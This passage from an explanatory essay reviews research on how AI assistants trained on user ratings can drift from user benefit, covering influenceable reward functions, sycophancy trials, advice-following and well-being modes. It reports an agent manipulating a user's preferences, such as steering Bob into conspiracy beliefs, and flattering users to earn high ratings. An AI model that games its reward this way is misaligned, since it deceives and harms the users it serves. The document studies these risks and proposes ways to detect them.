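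Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Real users know less, so steering is probably harder than the model implies. In the model, a refusal can also be misleading evidence about value. A developer who took the refusal to mean that the listener dislikes the singer would be wrong, because the songs are worth 9 units to the listener.

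### Judging an agent that changes the user's preferences

Shirali's listener wants the same thing throughout. But suppose someone asks an assistant to help them eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food, then later asks it for a burger. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives this example and adds that an assistant trained to maximise later satisfaction might learn to soothe the person's worries about their health, leaving them truly satisfied with burgers.

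Carroll and colleagues model a changing user by letting the user's reward function depend on a state of mind that the agent can alter. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first showing, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will have a positive total from the third showing onwards, even though the original Bob would object to every showing.

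They compare eight standards for judging such a system and find a fault in each:

| Standard | How it judges the agent | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the user's preferences at each moment | The agent gains by making the user easier to please |
| Final reward | By the user's preferences at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence that wins the user over is acceptable |
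| Initial reward | By the user's preferences at the start | The agent may resist later changes of mind, or push the user into a life they come to hate |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the user would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help the user develop better ones, and harmful influence is still possible |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but the agent must not alter how they develop | The agent may be unable to do anything useful |
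| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step at a time | The agent is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick, and the agent may still lead the user away from them |
| Unambiguous improvement | By every set of preferences the user could come to have, none of which may favour the agent's absence | Often only inaction qualifies |

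The initial-reward standard has the least obvious fault. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation but encourages clickbait, which earns reward at once but loses the user's trust later. With a long horizon, the agent takes that loss into account but also has time to benefit from changing the user. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the horizon is long enough, real-time reward favours influencing the user whenever the changed user would be easier to please on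 average.

This problem arises even if the agent knows the user's preferences perfectly at every moment, so better features can't determine which preferences should count. The numbers in Bob's example can't determine that either. The same numbers could describe someone who hated opera until they learned to enjoy it, and many people would welcome that influence. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which preferences count.

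### Immediate ratings and later results

Evidence from real assistants shows that approval and benefit can diverge. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that could lead users to false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

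Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. The method partly explains this difference, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one way to identify cases of users acting against their values. They also couldn't see regret that came after a conversation ended, or how the same users would have rated a different reply.

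The researchers then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and used the model to choose among up to 32 replies to each. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so training on its scores would probably neither cause disempowering replies nor prevent them.

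*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week randomised trial with 1,364 people. Every other day, most of them discussed personal matters with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the affirming AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others.

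That difference is small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. They had also instructed the AI to flatter, so the trial doesn't show that training on ratings would make an AI flatter people, but another experiment suggests that it might. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

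How often users follow an agent's advice can also be a misleading surrogate. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, in which 75% of those who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. The researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later, and found that the advice had not improved it. A developer who took compliance as a sign of good advice would therefore have overrated the assistant.

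Some effects may take repeated use to appear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. Across trials with 3,534 people, the impact depended on both that strength and how much exposure people had to the model. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a chatbot-character service, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This is weaker evidence of harm because only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the follow-up. The study also measured contact with others only at the follow-up, so unhappiness may have come first.

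In other cases, high ratings went with lasting benefits. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Users rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.9 out of 10, while a control group gave a survey without a chatbot 5.8. Sudden insights were reported by 62% of users and 19% of the control group. A week later, those figures were 56% and 23%, and the study found a sustained reduction in distress.

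*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) also found a real benefit, but the initial ratings overstated how long the chatbot's advantage would last. The chatbot's lead over the control group in willingness to recommend fell from 0.86 standard deviations to 0.32 in two weeks. The chatbot had also made users feel more accountable for their goals at first, but after two weeks it did so no more than a questionnaire.

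Personalisation has so far shown no such divergence. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two personalised ones and found no significant difference in how appropriate users thought the replies were, or in how much they later regretted their decisions or what they had shared.

The two chatbots with lasting benefits each had a specific task, and their immediate ratings probably reflected how well they did it. An assistant that discusses whatever is on someone's mind can more easily earn a high rating by agreeing with them.

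### Should assistants optimise for well-being?

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers rely too much on immediate satisfaction and should account for long-term effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. They don't claim that training on ratings is the only cause of these problems.

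*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes, more specifically, that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users of this mode would decide whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them. In one example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Saying that the other person is probably just busy may be fine once, but repeating it for weeks can stop the user from facing the truth.

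They suggest three training signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

- features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective
- a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out
- comparisons of whole conversations by their later results, such as how much the user regrets

The first two are surrogates, and training could make them invalid, as it did with satisfaction in the flattery example. An assistant could learn to end every reply by asking how the other person might see things, whether or not the question helped.

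The main worry is paternalism, because any definition of well-being includes contested values, and a company that optimises for one may impose those values on its users. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see brief reasons for any pushback and be able to overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want companies to audit these too.

This answers much of the worry, but it makes the mode least effective for people who want help resisting their own later requests. If the user can always overrule the assistant, someone who asked it to refuse them junk food will still get it when they later insist. If the assistant still refuses, it is enforcing one set of the user's preferences against another, which is the privileged-reward standard with the user's earlier self deciding which preferences count.

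An optional mode may also fail to reach the people who need it most, since many of them will prefer the flattering alternative. But the 54.6% who chose the affirming AI did so after short conversations, without knowing how weeks of use might affect them. So their choice is weak evidence that people would reject a less agreeable assistant if they knew the likely effects. A company could tell users about those effects and still leave the choice to them.

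### Keeping a surrogate up to date

The simplest check is to ask people later. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a report on recommender systems, treats settings that users control as the best evidence of what they want over the long run, though only a fraction of users adjust them. It also recommends surveys, including outside surveys of regret to check whether a platform serves its users' long-term preferences.

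Reported regret is more informative than its absence. A delayed survey uses the final-reward standard, so an agent can pass it by changing what the user thinks. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

Preferences an assistant has saved also need checking. Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, imagine a traveller who agrees to use a less convenient airport if it saves at least $100. If the assistant saves this as a rule and the traveller keeps accepting the results, the rule may last long after the traveller has come to care more about a shorter journey to the airport. Long and Chilton recommend letting users see and edit saved preferences, and having the assistant ask from time to time whether a rule still applies.

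People check an assistant's work less as they come to trust it. They may read only the summary of a booking instead of the full itinerary, for example. A lack of complaints is then weaker evidence that the bookings are good, even if neither the assistant nor the user's values have changed.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to repeat their well-being evaluations after every major update. A developer can use the same occasion to test the surrogate:

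1. Keep a random group of users on the old version.
2. Some weeks later, ask both groups about the outcome that matters.
3. Among users who gave the same immediate rating, compare the later outcomes under the two versions.
4. If they differ, refit the score with the new data, and add a feature if the same score still covers both good and bad replies.
5. Repeat the test after training on the new score, because the agent now has a new target.

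Before dividing users by rating, a developer needs about 390 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial (0.2 standard deviations). If only 37% of people respond, as in the Character.AI study, the developer would have to invite more than 1,000 people per group, and those who respond may not be typical.

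Refitting can also fail if the agent has already changed its users. Carroll and colleagues note that once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will tell anyone who asks that he wants more conspiracy theories, so retraining on his current preferences would preserve the damage. A developer could show some of the new version's conversations, with its users' consent, to the group that stayed on the old version and ask whether they would want an assistant like that. But people who haven't used the new version may object to changes that its users have good reason to welcome.
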